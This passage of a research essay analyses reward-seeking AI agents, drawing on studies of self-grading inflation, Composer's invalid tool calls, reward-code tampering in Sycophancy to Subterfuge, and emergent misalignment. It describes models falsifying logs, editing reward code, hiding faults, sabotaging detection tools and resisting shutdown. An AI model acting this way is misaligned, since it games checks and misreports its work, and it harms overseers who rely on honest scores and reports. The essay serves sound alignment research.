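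The fourth and fifth claims concern agents that try to learn what the user wants. One such agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about the intended function, so in the grid it goes straight to the user if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. Under assumptions like those above, it would influence the user's feedback only to make that feedback more informative. It could still cause harm in doing so, for instance by forcibly interrogating the user.

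The other agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. If that policy is to go to the user and stay there, the agent can predict that the user would have corrected the function to reward diamonds, so it collects them. Its only reason to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about this hypothetical one. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

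### From a reward maximiser to a learned goal

Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that already maximises reward and study tampering as a means to that end. They leave open what a trained model might come to want for its own sake. The first claim still applies to a language model that has learned to value the stored number, because its argument depends only on which things lie on a path from the agent's actions to its goal.

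The second through fifth claims are harder to apply. Each changes the formula that the agent maximises, which a designer can do in a program that searches explicitly for the best plan. But nobody knows how to write such a formula into the weights of a language model. Developers would have to train the model and hope it learned to judge its options as intended. If it instead learned to value whatever number ends up in the table, a formula that works for a different agent would not restrain it.

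The timing of rewards also differs. The grid agent receives a reward at every step, so it misses reward it could have earned while it walks to a setting tile, and tampering earlier raises its reward for more steps. A language model that receives one score at the end gains nothing extra from tampering early. It could do all the work honestly and change the number only at the last moment, or only if the score turned out to be low. Everitt and colleagues model agents that learn while acting, but they expect many of their results to hold in some form when training collects attempts first and updates the model later. They leave the details to further work.

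Another difference is that the grid agent must still push objects into the goal area, whereas a model that can write the number itself does not need to do any part of the task.

### What happens at the maximum

An agent that has changed its score to 1.0, the highest that the reward model ever gives, gains nothing from a higher number if it values getting full marks. If it wants the number to be as large as possible, it might write a larger one. A common computer format for decimal numbers can hold values up to about 1.8 × 10^308, and an agent could store a larger value by changing the format.

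Training on scores between 0 and 1 does not distinguish an agent that wants the highest expected number from one that places no extra value on anything above 1.0, since no episode offers more than 1. The two would act differently if offered a choice between a certain 1.0 and a 1% chance of 1,000, with 0 otherwise. The gamble is worth 10 on average, so the first agent would take it, while the second would choose the certain 1.0.

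Redwood Research gives a reason why training might produce a goal with such a limit. Many algorithms cap how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually at around 20%, so beyond some point a higher reward brings no further reinforcement. A model that took large risks for extreme rewards would therefore do worse in training than one whose interest in reward levelled off. The argument depends on rewards being large enough to reach the cap, so it is weaker where every score lies between 0 and 1.

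If the trainer reduces every score above 1 to 1, as the software in *HaPRL* does with its judge's scores, an agent that values the entry in the table would still prefer writing 1,000 there to writing 1.0. An agent that values the score after this reduction would gain nothing from the larger number, because the result is 1 either way.

Even an agent that wants a score no higher than 1.0 may have a reason to guard it. If there is a 2% chance that an automatic check will restore the honest score of 0.5 before the trainer reads the table, the expected score is 0.99. Halving that chance would raise it to 0.995. An agent with no other goals would put considerable effort into even this small gain. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne use the same reasoning to argue that an agent would guard its camera forever.

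A model with other motivations would be more likely to stop. If it also cared slightly about fast programs, it might go back to improving the code once its score was safe. Redwood Research describes a worse version of this effect in models that want influence over how an AI system behaves in use. Once such a model has most of the near-term influence it can get, a small interest in long-term influence could start to guide more of its decisions. Similarly, a model that has secured its score could start acting on its other values, good or bad.

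### How the end of the episode limits the agent

A reward-on-the-episode seeker needs the number to stay high only until the trainer uses it for that episode. After that, it has no reason to hide what it did, keep an altered script in place or resist retraining. It would have reason to avoid detection only if detection could come in time to lower the current score.

Redwood Research therefore expects attempts to seize the reward signal to be fairly noticeable, at least before developers start training against them. The model also gains nothing by waiting for a safer opportunity, as a model with long-term goals might, because the current episode is its only chance to get what it wants.

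How much harm the model could do depends on how long it believes the episode lasts, which may differ from the length used in training. A model that receives its score after building one training environment is unlikely to have time to seize lasting power first. If it treats its whole period of use as one episode, it might take control of the company's computers to secure the number.

After training, there may be no score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that nothing then ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to what its developers intend, because the approval it was pursuing is undefined. In the coding example, a model that values the entry in a particular table might have nothing to pursue, while a model that values "a high score for this task" might create a score file and fill it in. Redwood Research thinks it quite plausible that such a model would act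 as though it were still in training, since in some cases it might be.

### When a model's own grade is its reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave small language models direct control over their reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

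| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the last two conditions, the model wrote an answer and then graded it from 0 to 1. These two conditions used the same prompts and differed only in how the grade was linked to the reward.

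Africa and Ting also prove a simple result about the incentive. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some action always earns 1. Let r_task be the most that honest work can earn on average in one step, with r_task below 1. Then choosing honest work at any step costs the agent at least

1 − r_task

This is because the agent can get a reward of 1 at every later step whatever it does now, so it can never make up reward it misses at this step. If honest work earns at most 0.2, the agent gives up at least 0.8 with each honest step. The result describes the best policy for an agent that maximises reward, not how quickly training would find that policy.

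On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, grade inflation was about 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on the film reviews.

The Honest condition also showed inflation of about 0.55 on summarisation, but none or almost none on the other two tasks. Africa and Ting attribute the inflation to the model's existing overconfidence, though training may have added to it. Their algorithm reinforced the answer and the grade together, so when a good answer earned a high reward, the grade beside it also became more likely. If the model tended to give good answers high grades, this could have raised its grades in general, since nothing rewarded accurate grading.

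The same feature helps explain why accuracy stagnated in the Selfgrade condition. The model's own grade determined how strongly training reinforced an answer, so training favored better answers only if the model graded them higher. Once the model graded almost everything near 1, its grades did little to separate better answers from worse ones. Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so models did not always inflate grades instead of doing the task.

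Africa and Ting call this behaviour wireheading, but the models did not alter any part of the reward process. They asked the models for a grade and used it as the reward. The grade was both the verdict and the stored number, so the experiment can't show which of the two a model might value. It also doesn't show that the models valued either, because training would make high grades more common even in a model that didn't know grades affected its reward. A model that valued the number should look for another way to raise it if its grade stopped counting, but Africa and Ting did not test this.

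They tested only two fairly small models and a very simple way of inflating reward. They warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect the reward, for instance to influence whether developers release the models.

### EURISKO and the false discoverer

A much older program shows how a rule can gain a high score by falsifying the record used to calculate it. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that searched for new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in areas such as mathematics, circuit design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. The program gave each heuristic a Worth between 0 and 1,000 and, other things being equal, preferred to use those with higher Worth.

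One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not see what it was doing so well, so they monitored it. They found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 falsified the evidence of which heuristic had discovered what, and so gained credit for other heuristics' work. It did not write 999 into its own record, so in the coding example, this is closer to editing the timer log than to editing the score table.

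H59 was also only a rule, with no plans or picture of the world, so it can't have valued its Worth. EURISKO produced many heuristics and favoured those with high scores, so a heuristic could do well by inflating its own score. Another heuristic called for the removal of every heuristic EURISKO had created. EURISKO removed that heuristic early on under its own rule, which ended the problem. Both heuristics could interfere with the system, but only H59's interference helped it persist.

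Lenat found this kind of interference particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

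## Actual, hypothetical and changing reward processes

Suppose two coding agents both value the reward model's rating, and both get a task that the reward model will probably never rate. One wants its work to actually receive a high rating, so it has a reason to get the work rated. The other wants its work to be such that the reward model would rate it highly, so it just does the work. The agents value the same component but differ in whether the rating has to be actual or can be hypothetical. Carlsmith describes three distinctions of this kind in a footnote and calls them "somewhat conceptually hazy".

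### Reward given and reward that would be given

Suppose the developers put the agent to work for customers and train on a random tenth of its episodes. Only those episodes get a rating and an entry in the score table. The agent could print odd warnings, which would make the developers more likely to select the episode but would lower its score.

| What the agent does | Chance of selection | Score if selected | Expected score, counting no score as 0 |
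|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Prints odd warnings | 50% | 0.6 | 0.30 |

An agent that values the score it actually receives would print the warnings, while one that values the score it would receive if selected would work normally. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that training might make the first goal less likely, because it would penalise a model that sacrifices reward to get an episode selected.

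He cites an exchange on this between the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. Ngo argued that a model that wanted reward would behave strangely whenever developers used it without intending to reward it, because its priority would be to convince them to add the episode to the training data. He thought people would notice this, and doubted that reward was a natural goal for a model to learn. Christiano replied that a model that gave up reward to get an episode into the training data would do worse in the episodes used for training, so training would remove the behaviour. He expected a model to maximise reward on the assumption that the episode was in training.

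Ngo objected that selection can depend on what the model does. Suppose developers credibly tell an agent that they will train on its work only if it misbehaves badly. An agent that maximises reward given selection should then misbehave just enough to be selected. Christiano answered that the misbehaviour would score badly, so the model would learn to ignore how its actions affect selection. They seem to read "given selection" differently. Ngo's agent considers only actions that would lead to selection, while Christiano's assumes that the developers will select the episode whatever the agent does.

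A toy calculation shows when Christiano's argument works. Suppose developers select option i with probability s_i and give it the score R_i, and the training algorithm subtracts a baseline b from every score. Episodes they don't select leave the weights alone. The average push on option i is then

w_i = s_i (R_i − b)

and training moves probability towards options with an above-average w. If b is 0.7, the warnings get −0.05 and normal work gets +0.01, so training discourages the warnings. But if b is 0.5, the warnings get +0.05 and normal work only +0.03. Training then favours the warnings despite their lower score, because more of those episodes enter training. The switch happens at a baseline of 0.55. An average of scores for these two options alone would always lie above that, but an average that included harder tasks might not.

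The same formula can favour staying out of training. If an honest attempt at a hard task would score 0.2, the baseline is 0.5 and the episode is certain to be selected for training, the attempt gets −0.3. Anything that makes the developers discard the episode gets 0, which is higher.

Something similar happened to Composer, a coding model that the software company Cursor trains partly on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the team originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't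 penalise code it hadn't written.

A model that values actual reward, and prefers no reward to a negative one, would have a reason to break the call, while a model that assumes selection would not. However, the formula describes how training changes any model's behaviour, whether or not the model has a goal about reward. The Composer case therefore shows that training can favour interfering with selection, but it does not show what Composer valued.

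### A fixed process and the process in force

Carlsmith's second distinction concerns time. A model trained in 2023 might learn to do whatever the 2023 reward process would reward, and keep doing so in 2024. Or it might learn to seek reward from whatever process is actually evaluating it at the time.

In the coding example, suppose January's reward model gives a padded report 0.9 and a plain one 0.8. In June, the developers replace it with one that lowers the padded report's score to 0.5 and leaves the plain one's unchanged. An agent that still values the January reward model's rating keeps padding its reports, while one that values the current reward model's rating stops.

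Only the second agent gains by rewriting June's grading instructions, because the first agent's goal depends on what January's model would have said, which the rewriting can't change. Carlsmith adds that a fixed goal gives other people less reason to interfere with the process. But training in June would penalise the padding, so his "current take" is that fixed goals are less likely than changeable ones.

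That argument holds only if the developers keep training after the change. If they stopped in May, the two agents would have identical records. A single change might also replace a fixed goal about January's process with a fixed goal about June's. Repeated changes would give a clearer advantage to a model that works out the current rules.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example of a model taking a scoring rule from its surroundings. The researchers asked a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved late in training, for a random odd number. An apparently stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. This fits a model that values reward from whichever process is in force better than one that values a fixed set of rules, though a single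 answer can't establish what the model valued.

Developers might want this flexibility. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a desire to score well on what it believes is the current scoring function, and training it to believe developers' statements about scoring. Developers could then redirect the model by describing a new scoring function.

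The same flexibility could let others redirect the model. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that a person or another AI could promise such a model reward in exchange for help against its developers. Even without being contacted, the model might start helping in advance if it expected somebody else to gain power and reward past assistance. An agent that cared only about January's process would have no interest in the offer.

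### Physical and hypothetical evaluators

A model could care about the output of a physical process, or about what some hypothetical evaluators would think. Carlsmith considers this distinction even less clear than the previous one. The two overlap, because after the developers delete January's reward model, an agent that still values that reward model's rating cares about the output of a process that no longer runs.

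In the earlier example of the program that fails on empty files, flattering or pressuring the real engineer would not help an agent that values what a careful, imaginary engineer would think. Hiding the fault would still help if the imaginary engineer saw only the log and the report, but not if she knew everything the agent did.

Carlsmith thinks a model with a goal about a physical process has a relatively clear incentive to intervene in that process. He is less sure what a goal about a hypothetical process would lead to, though he still worries that it would encourage the model to seek power. For example, an agent unsure what its imaginary engineer would think might try to get more computing power to work it out.

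He doesn't argue separately for which of the two goals training would favour. The upstream rule suggests that a physical goal earns more reward if the agent can raise its real score without detection. If it can't, and the imagined evaluator agrees with the real one, both goals would earn the same.

A goal can also be hypothetical in one respect and physical in another. An agent that values the score it would get if selected has no reason to cause its selection. But the grading instructions are a real file, and rewriting them would raise that hypothetical score.

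### The return on one action

Agents that value the same number can also differ in how many of their actions they count. Redwood Research describes a "return-on-the-action seeker", which values only G_t, the discounted sum of rewards from its current action onwards. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and is undiscounted, this agent behaves the same as one that values reward on the episode.

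Caring about total reward can lead to different behavior from caring only about the current return if there are several rewards. Suppose the agent gets 0.6 for its code and later 0.5 for its report, without discounting. While writing the report, it could change the code's score in the table to 1.0, but the time this takes would lower the report's score to 0.4. The total would rise from 1.1 to 1.4, while the return from that point on would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. An agent that cares about the total would edit the table, and one that cares only about its current return would not.

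Actions can have different returns without creating a conflict. The return can be written as G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1}, where γ is the discount factor, so a higher return for a later action also raises the return for an earlier one. A model seeking a high return for the earlier action therefore has no reason to prevent a high return for the later one.

Developers can also separate the rewards deliberately, using a method called MONA. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner and the host, Daniel Filan, explain that each step gets a reward for its immediate result and for how sensible a person judges the step to be in the long term. The method rewards long-term plans only if people understand and approve of them.

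Suppose the agent moves some calculations to where the timer won't count them. In ordinary training, the later high score reinforces this edit. Under MONA, whether the edit is reinforced depends on a reviewer's approval, and a reviewer who can't see its purpose would probably rate it poorly.

According to Redwood Research, MONA favours return-on-the-action seekers over reward-on-the-episode seekers, but it could also produce a mixture of other motives. Developers could set the approval term to zero when they deploy the model. Every action would then share the final reward again, and the model would be just as useful. They might gain some safety, because a model could hardly take over in a single action.

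But the model might still cooperate across actions. An early action could open a way into the reward system, and a later one could use it to set every reward. If the model cared only about the reward for its current action, it would have no reason to reward the earlier one when it took the later one. But doing so would take almost no extra effort, so even slight concern for other actions' rewards might be enough. Redwood Research therefore doesn't find the difficulty of cooperating very reassuring. It also thinks the goal is somewhat less plausible when each action is a single token, which leaves little room for computation.

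### Rewards that cross into another episode

The period that training pushes a model to care about may be longer than what developers call an episode. Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that can either take 1 reward for itself each day or give 10 to the next day's agent, where the developers call each day an episode. An agent that always gives ends up with 10 a day, while one that always takes gets 1. Yet ordinary policy-gradient training teaches the agent to take, because it reinforces each day's action according to that day's reward, and taking adds 1 to that reward regardless of what happened the day before.

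In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested simple agents on a similar choice, with γ set to 0 so that later rewards shouldn't count. Basic algorithms ignored the future, as intended, but population-based training often did not. This method trains several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Because it compares learners after many steps, one that gave up immediate reward for later reward can score higher.

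Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings, also sometimes learned to give, in some runs almost 90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues then rotated learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own giving. This solved the problem in their simple tests but worked poorly in a simulated news recommender.

Developers who repeatedly keep the best of several training runs could therefore unintentionally encourage a model to look beyond one task. Carlsmith cautions that this selection among runs may exert much weaker pressure than the weight updates.

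### Goals that reach beyond the episode

A model could also learn a goal with a wider scope than anything training encourages. For instance, the coding agent might want high scores for every copy of itself. Pretraining could make this natural, because people usually refer to an AI system by one name that covers all its copies. Developers may strengthen the idea that the copies are one system by training them all to have the same character. But in the exchange with Christiano, Ngo argued that the concept of reward doesn't extend naturally to larger scales, and thought a goal about the current episode more likely.

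Training penalises the wider goal when episodes affect one another. Suppose the developers ask the agent, in a separately scored episode, whether it falsified the timer log. An agent that cares only about this score will confess if honesty earns more. One that cares about later copies may keep quiet so that the developers don't repair the timer, which loses it reward in this episode. Similarly, if several copies work on one program and each has its own score, helping another copy takes time from the agent's own task. Isolated episodes put much less pressure on the wider goal, so it could survive.

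An agent with the wider goal might also confess to protect that goal. It would do what training rewards until it had a better opportunity, which makes it a schemer in Carlsmith's terms. This is demanding because the agent has to do extra reasoning, recognise when training has ended, and resist helping other copies in the meantime. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would face less temptation, because it would have few chances to make any during training. Changing "reward for all copies" into "reward for this one" takes only a small adjustment, so training might make that change before the agent learned to prevent it.

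That similarity could also have the opposite effect, leading an agent that cares about one episode to gradually start caring about others over a long period of use, particularly if copies leave notes for each other. An agent with the wider goal also has a reason to pass tests before release, whereas one that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from being released. Redwood Research adds that a model that reflects on what it wants may end up with long-term goals, because a model that cares only about current reward has less reason to preserve that goal.

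These arguments suggest that weight updates favour goals about the current episode, at least when episodes interact, while developers' tests and long periods of use favour goals that extend beyond it. They don't show which pressure is stronger.

### When there is no reward process

If a customer runs the coding agent on its own computers after training ends, there is no reward model or score table. The customer might still time the agent's programs, so an agent that values timer logs in general could have something to pursue, unlike one that values entries in the training table.

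A model might also keep valuing the verdict when the grader changes, if it has learned a broad idea of what a grader is. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" for the reward model in training, the system that scores a test, and the system that watches a model in use. A model that learned to please graders in this broad sense might look for whichever one was present. Højmark and colleagues warn that even a model trained with a perfect grader could generalise badly where nobody grades it, or where the grader no longer has any leverage.

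In some products, training continues during use. Jackson and colleagues turn Composer users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. A model that expected to receive reward in that setting would often be right.

If a reward-seeker has strong evidence that there is no reward, its behaviour is "quite underdetermined", according to Redwood Research. It might act as though it were in training, fall back on other motives, or reflect on what to pursue, with unpredictable results.

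Christiano suggested that in ordinary use "reward" still clearly means the reward the episode would have received if the developers had sampled it for training. Another participant in the exchange asked what this could mean for an AI that had copied itself to another server just before its laboratory blew up. Christiano agreed that some cases are ambiguous and said agents might even seek them out.

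### Acting as if in training

Redwood Research distinguishes "conditioning" reward-seekers, which always act as though they might be in training, from those that give their other motives more influence when training seems unlikely. This distinction concerns the balance between reward and the model's other motives, whereas Christiano asks whether a model would sacrifice reward to be selected.

The difference can be expressed in a simple model. Let p be the agent's probability that it is in training, F(a) the score that action a would get there, and O(a) the action's value according to the agent's other motives. A conditioning agent chooses the action with the highest

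F(a) + O(a)

whatever p is, while a non-conditioning agent maximises

p F(a) + O(a)

Suppose a report that hides the empty-file fault would score 0.8 and one that admits it would score 0.5. The agent also cares a little about its user, so it values admitting the fault at an extra 0.1. The conditioning agent compares 0.8 for hiding the fault with 0.6 for admitting it, so it hides the fault even if it is almost certain that training has ended. The non-conditioning agent hides it only if 0.8p is greater than 0.5p + 0.1, which requires p to be above one-third. At p = 0.05, it compares 0.04 with 0.125 and admits the fault.

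Training penalises the non-conditioning agent whenever its p falls below one-third, because it then scores 0.5 instead of 0.8. But Redwood Research points out that this pressure may be weak if, during training, the model is always less confident that it is in use than it will be later. If p never falls below 0.5 in training, both agents always hide the fault and earn the same reward.

The non-conditioning agent behaves better here only because its other motive is good. If it had a slight desire for power instead, that desire would gain influence in the same way. A conditioning agent has drawbacks too, because it imagines the most likely way it could be in training. When working in a customer's software, it might look for hidden tests and write its report for a grader who isn't there.

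Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it tries tricks in the fake one to get more reward. A non-conditioning reward-seeker would do this, but so would a model that had only learned certain habits in simulated environments.

### Expected behaviour by component

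The table applies these distinctions to each component of the reward process, assuming the agent can interfere and expects no penalty. "Unclear" marks cells where the goal, as described, doesn't determine what the agent would do.

| What the agent counts | Values the sensor reading | Values the verdict | Values the stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the process actually produces | Gets its program timed, then improves or falsifies the log | Gets its work rated, then seeks a high rating | Gets the episode entered in the table, then raises the entry |
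| What selection would produce | Makes sure that any timer would show a short time | Writes for the reward model or alters its instructions | Leaves a program ready to raise an entry if one appears |
| A fixed past process | Aims for a short time on the old timer's terms | Writes for the old reward model | Unclear: the old table may no longer exist |
| The process in force | Adapts to the current timer or falsifies its log | Learns what the current evaluator likes or changes its standards | Finds and edits the current table |
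| A hypothetical process | Unclear: depends on whether the imagined timer can be fooled | Unclear: depends on what the imagined evaluator would know | Unclear: an imagined table has no entry to edit |
| The current action | Interferes only with readings that follow from this action | Seeks approval of this action, including its later results | Raises only rewards that count towards this action's return |
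| The current episode | Protects a false log until the episode ends | Conceals faults until the episode ends | Guards the number until the trainer has used it |
| Other episodes too | Corrupts the timer for later runs | Seeks lasting influence over the evaluator | Alters the scoring script for other copies |
| No process present, acts as if in training | Unclear: may time the program itself or prepare for an imagined timer | Writes for the grader it thinks most likely | Unclear: may search for a table or create one |
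| No process present, other motives gain weight | Unclear: depends on the other motives | Unclear: depends on the other motives | Unclear: depends on the other motives |

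## Whether one kind of manipulation leads to another

Suppose training has taught the coding agent to hide work from the timer, and its next task lets it write to the score table. By the upstream rule, it has a reason to edit the table if it values the stored number, but not if it values only the timer log. The component the agent values should therefore limit how far its manipulation spreads.

Researchers can test how far manipulation spreads by training a model on one kind of reward hacking and then giving it opportunities for other kinds. If the model takes up every other kind just as readily, including conduct that couldn't raise its score, then it is poorly described as valuing a single component of the reward process.

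### From flattery to editing reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment of this sort on an Anthropic model of the time. They started from a version trained to be helpful but not trained to avoid harm, and let it reason in a hidden space before answering. They trained it on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, then tested it on a task that was not in its training.

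| Task | What the model could do to score well | Link affected | Part of the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions | Agree with the user's politics | Verdict, with the evaluator unchanged | Yes |
| Flattery | Give insincere praise | Verdict, with the evaluator unchanged | Yes |
| Checklist | Mark unfinished work as done | Sensor reading | Yes |
| Reward code | Rewrite the code that calculates its reward | Verdict and stored number | No |

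In one example of flattery, the model rated a user's poem highly although its hidden reasoning called the poem bad.

After the full sequence, the model rewrote its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of those it also altered tests that could have exposed the change. As a control, Denison and colleagues gave the final task to the starting model, which had not gone through the sequence, and it never tampered in 100,000 trials. At a rate of 0.14%, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

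Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made it tamper with its reward less often, but didn't stop it completely. Adding harmlessness training to the gameable tasks didn't prevent the tampering either.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the experiment as direct evidence that flawed evaluators can teach a model to exploit its evaluation in general. The retraining result supports this, since discouraging flattery would not affect code editing if the two behaviors had nothing in common.

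But the tampering was rare, occurring about once in 730 trials. A model that strongly valued the stored number and saw that it could edit the code should have done so far more often. The model may have cared only slightly about the number, overlooked the opportunity, or expected to be caught. A goal about the sensor reading alone probably didn't produce the 45 cases, because editing the reward code leaves the reading unchanged.

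### Four explanations of spread

The model might value the stored number and use any means to raise it. It might value being scored as successful at the task, without distinguishing the log from the verdict or the number. Training might have taught it to see itself as a cheater, so it behaves as it expects a cheater to behave. Or it might have picked up many separate habits, some of which happen to fit the new task.

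| Explanation | Where manipulation should spread | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Values the stored number | To any link where interference raises the actual score | Conduct that can't affect the score |
| Values success as scored | To whatever looks like the scoring method in the new task | Conduct unrelated to success at a task |
| Sees itself as a cheater | To cheating of all kinds, and perhaps to other wrongdoing | Little, unless the model took the original cheating to be permitted |
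| Has separate habits | To hacks that resemble the ones it practised | Its response to unfamiliar opportunities |

The 45 cases fit each of these explanations to some extent. Separate habits could explain them even though the model had never practised editing reward code. It had practised changing a checklist file to make its work look complete, and editing reward code may not have been a large step from there. Later experiments distinguish the explanations better by testing for misconduct unrelated to reward, or by testing exploits that differ more from those in training.

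### From harmless cheating to wider misconduct

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating. In each example, the assistant was given a small task, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and exploited the way its answer would be scored. For instance, if a program would score the answer by counting certain words, the assistant could repeat those words. The examples manipulated the verdict without changing the evaluator.

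In testing, the models hacked new tasks. They also preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when they could write their own reward function, wrote one that gave them high reward. The grader and reward-function tests still concerned the evaluator's verdict, but they let the models choose or replace the evaluator, which the models had not practised.

One of the four, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also changed in ways unrelated to scores. It wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, gave some users dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

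The models learned by imitating the examples, and reward did not affect their weight updates. A goal about the stored number therefore can't have spread by earning more reward, as it could in reinforcement learning. The models might have inferred such a goal from the examples, but the examples fit a goal of scoring well by the stated method more closely. Neither goal explains the models' fantasies about dictatorship.

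Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, object that experiments like this one may not reflect how misconduct arises in real training, because most of the examples were deliberate demonstrations of hacking. Training a model on little except cheating would plausibly teach it to play the role of a cheater.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more realistic tasks, which were coding tasks that Anthropic used in its actual reinforcement learning. They first told the model about some possible hacks, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents like those in the experiments on reward-model biases. Each hack made the tests report a pass for a program that didn't solve the problem, so it manipulated the sensor reading and the verdict together.

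The tests then mostly measured behaviour outside the reward process. At about the time the model learned to hack, its behaviour got worse on all the misalignment evaluations. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about hiding its real aims. In 12% of trials, it sabotaged code for a tool meant to detect reward hacking.

Sabotaging the tool might protect later hacks, but it would not raise the model's score on the current task, so a model that sought reward only on the current episode would gain nothing from it, whichever part of the reward process it valued. A model that wanted reward over a longer period might sabotage the tool, and so would one that simply behaved as it thought a saboteur would.

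When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. This is hard to explain if the misconduct came from a goal about the verdict or the stored number, since the hacks earned the same reward with or without permission. It makes sense if a model learns something different about itself when it hacks against its developers' wishes than when it hacks with their permission.

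### How reliably the misconduct spreads

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with open training software and four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. As in the original experiment, their training tasks allowed three hacks that produced a false pass, and they used six evaluations of misconduct. They adjusted the evaluations to remove false positives such as gibberish.

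All four models still learned to hack in most runs when the instructions described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. Both Olmo models also learned to hack when only the synthetic documents described the hacks, but both GPT-OSS models did not. The table gives misconduct rates for the Olmo runs that learned to hack from the documents, with the average over all six evaluations in the last column.

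| Run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Most of the overall rate comes from one evaluation, framing a colleague, which accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the first run. If these models had come to see themselves as generally bad, the misconduct would probably be spread more evenly across evaluations. Misconduct also rose slightly in a comparison run of Olmo 7B with the same training but no working hacks, so hacking may not have caused all of the increase in that model.

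For two of the models, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the synthetic documents raised the rate of misconduct before any reinforcement learning, when the models had not yet hacked anything in training. Training on documents about hacking can apparently be enough on its own to change how a model behaves. This fits an explanation based on self-image, but it weakens the claim that a model's self-image comes from its own cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect from documents alone.

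Golechha and colleagues also varied a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With a high penalty, models learned to hack while their written reasoning described solving the problem honestly. These models misbehaved less in other ways than models that reasoned openly about the hack. Golechha and colleagues suggest that hacking without reasoning about it may reflect memorisation. If so, the hack would be close to a habit, with no particular effect on the model's other behaviour, whereas reasoning about cheating would give training a more general pattern to strengthen.

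Reinforcement learning without any such documents has also made open models hack often, with almost no increase in wider misconduct. Learning to hack therefore doesn't always lead to wider misconduct. Since a model's hacking can spread to new tasks without that misconduct, self-image can't fully explain why hacking spreads.

### From one exploit to another

Khalifa and colleagues built a small task in which they could measure hacking exactly. The model gets some numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. One file contains the puzzle and another contains the test, and the model can change both. It can earn reward by solving the puzzle, weakening the test or making the puzzle easier.

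When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on this task by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. They then repeated the training on the other six, but first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that cheated. This time, most of the six learned to hack to some degree, though Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever did.

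Two models each used only one kind of hack. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the cheating solutions, hacked 96.3% of the time in the final evaluation, always by overriding the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had not seen any, hacked 60.7% of the time, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. The 7B model therefore tampered with the evaluator, while the 3B model falsified what the evaluator received.

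A model that values the verdict or the stored number could use either method. Each model used only one, as one would expect from a habit, but a model with a goal could also settle on the method it had found easiest.

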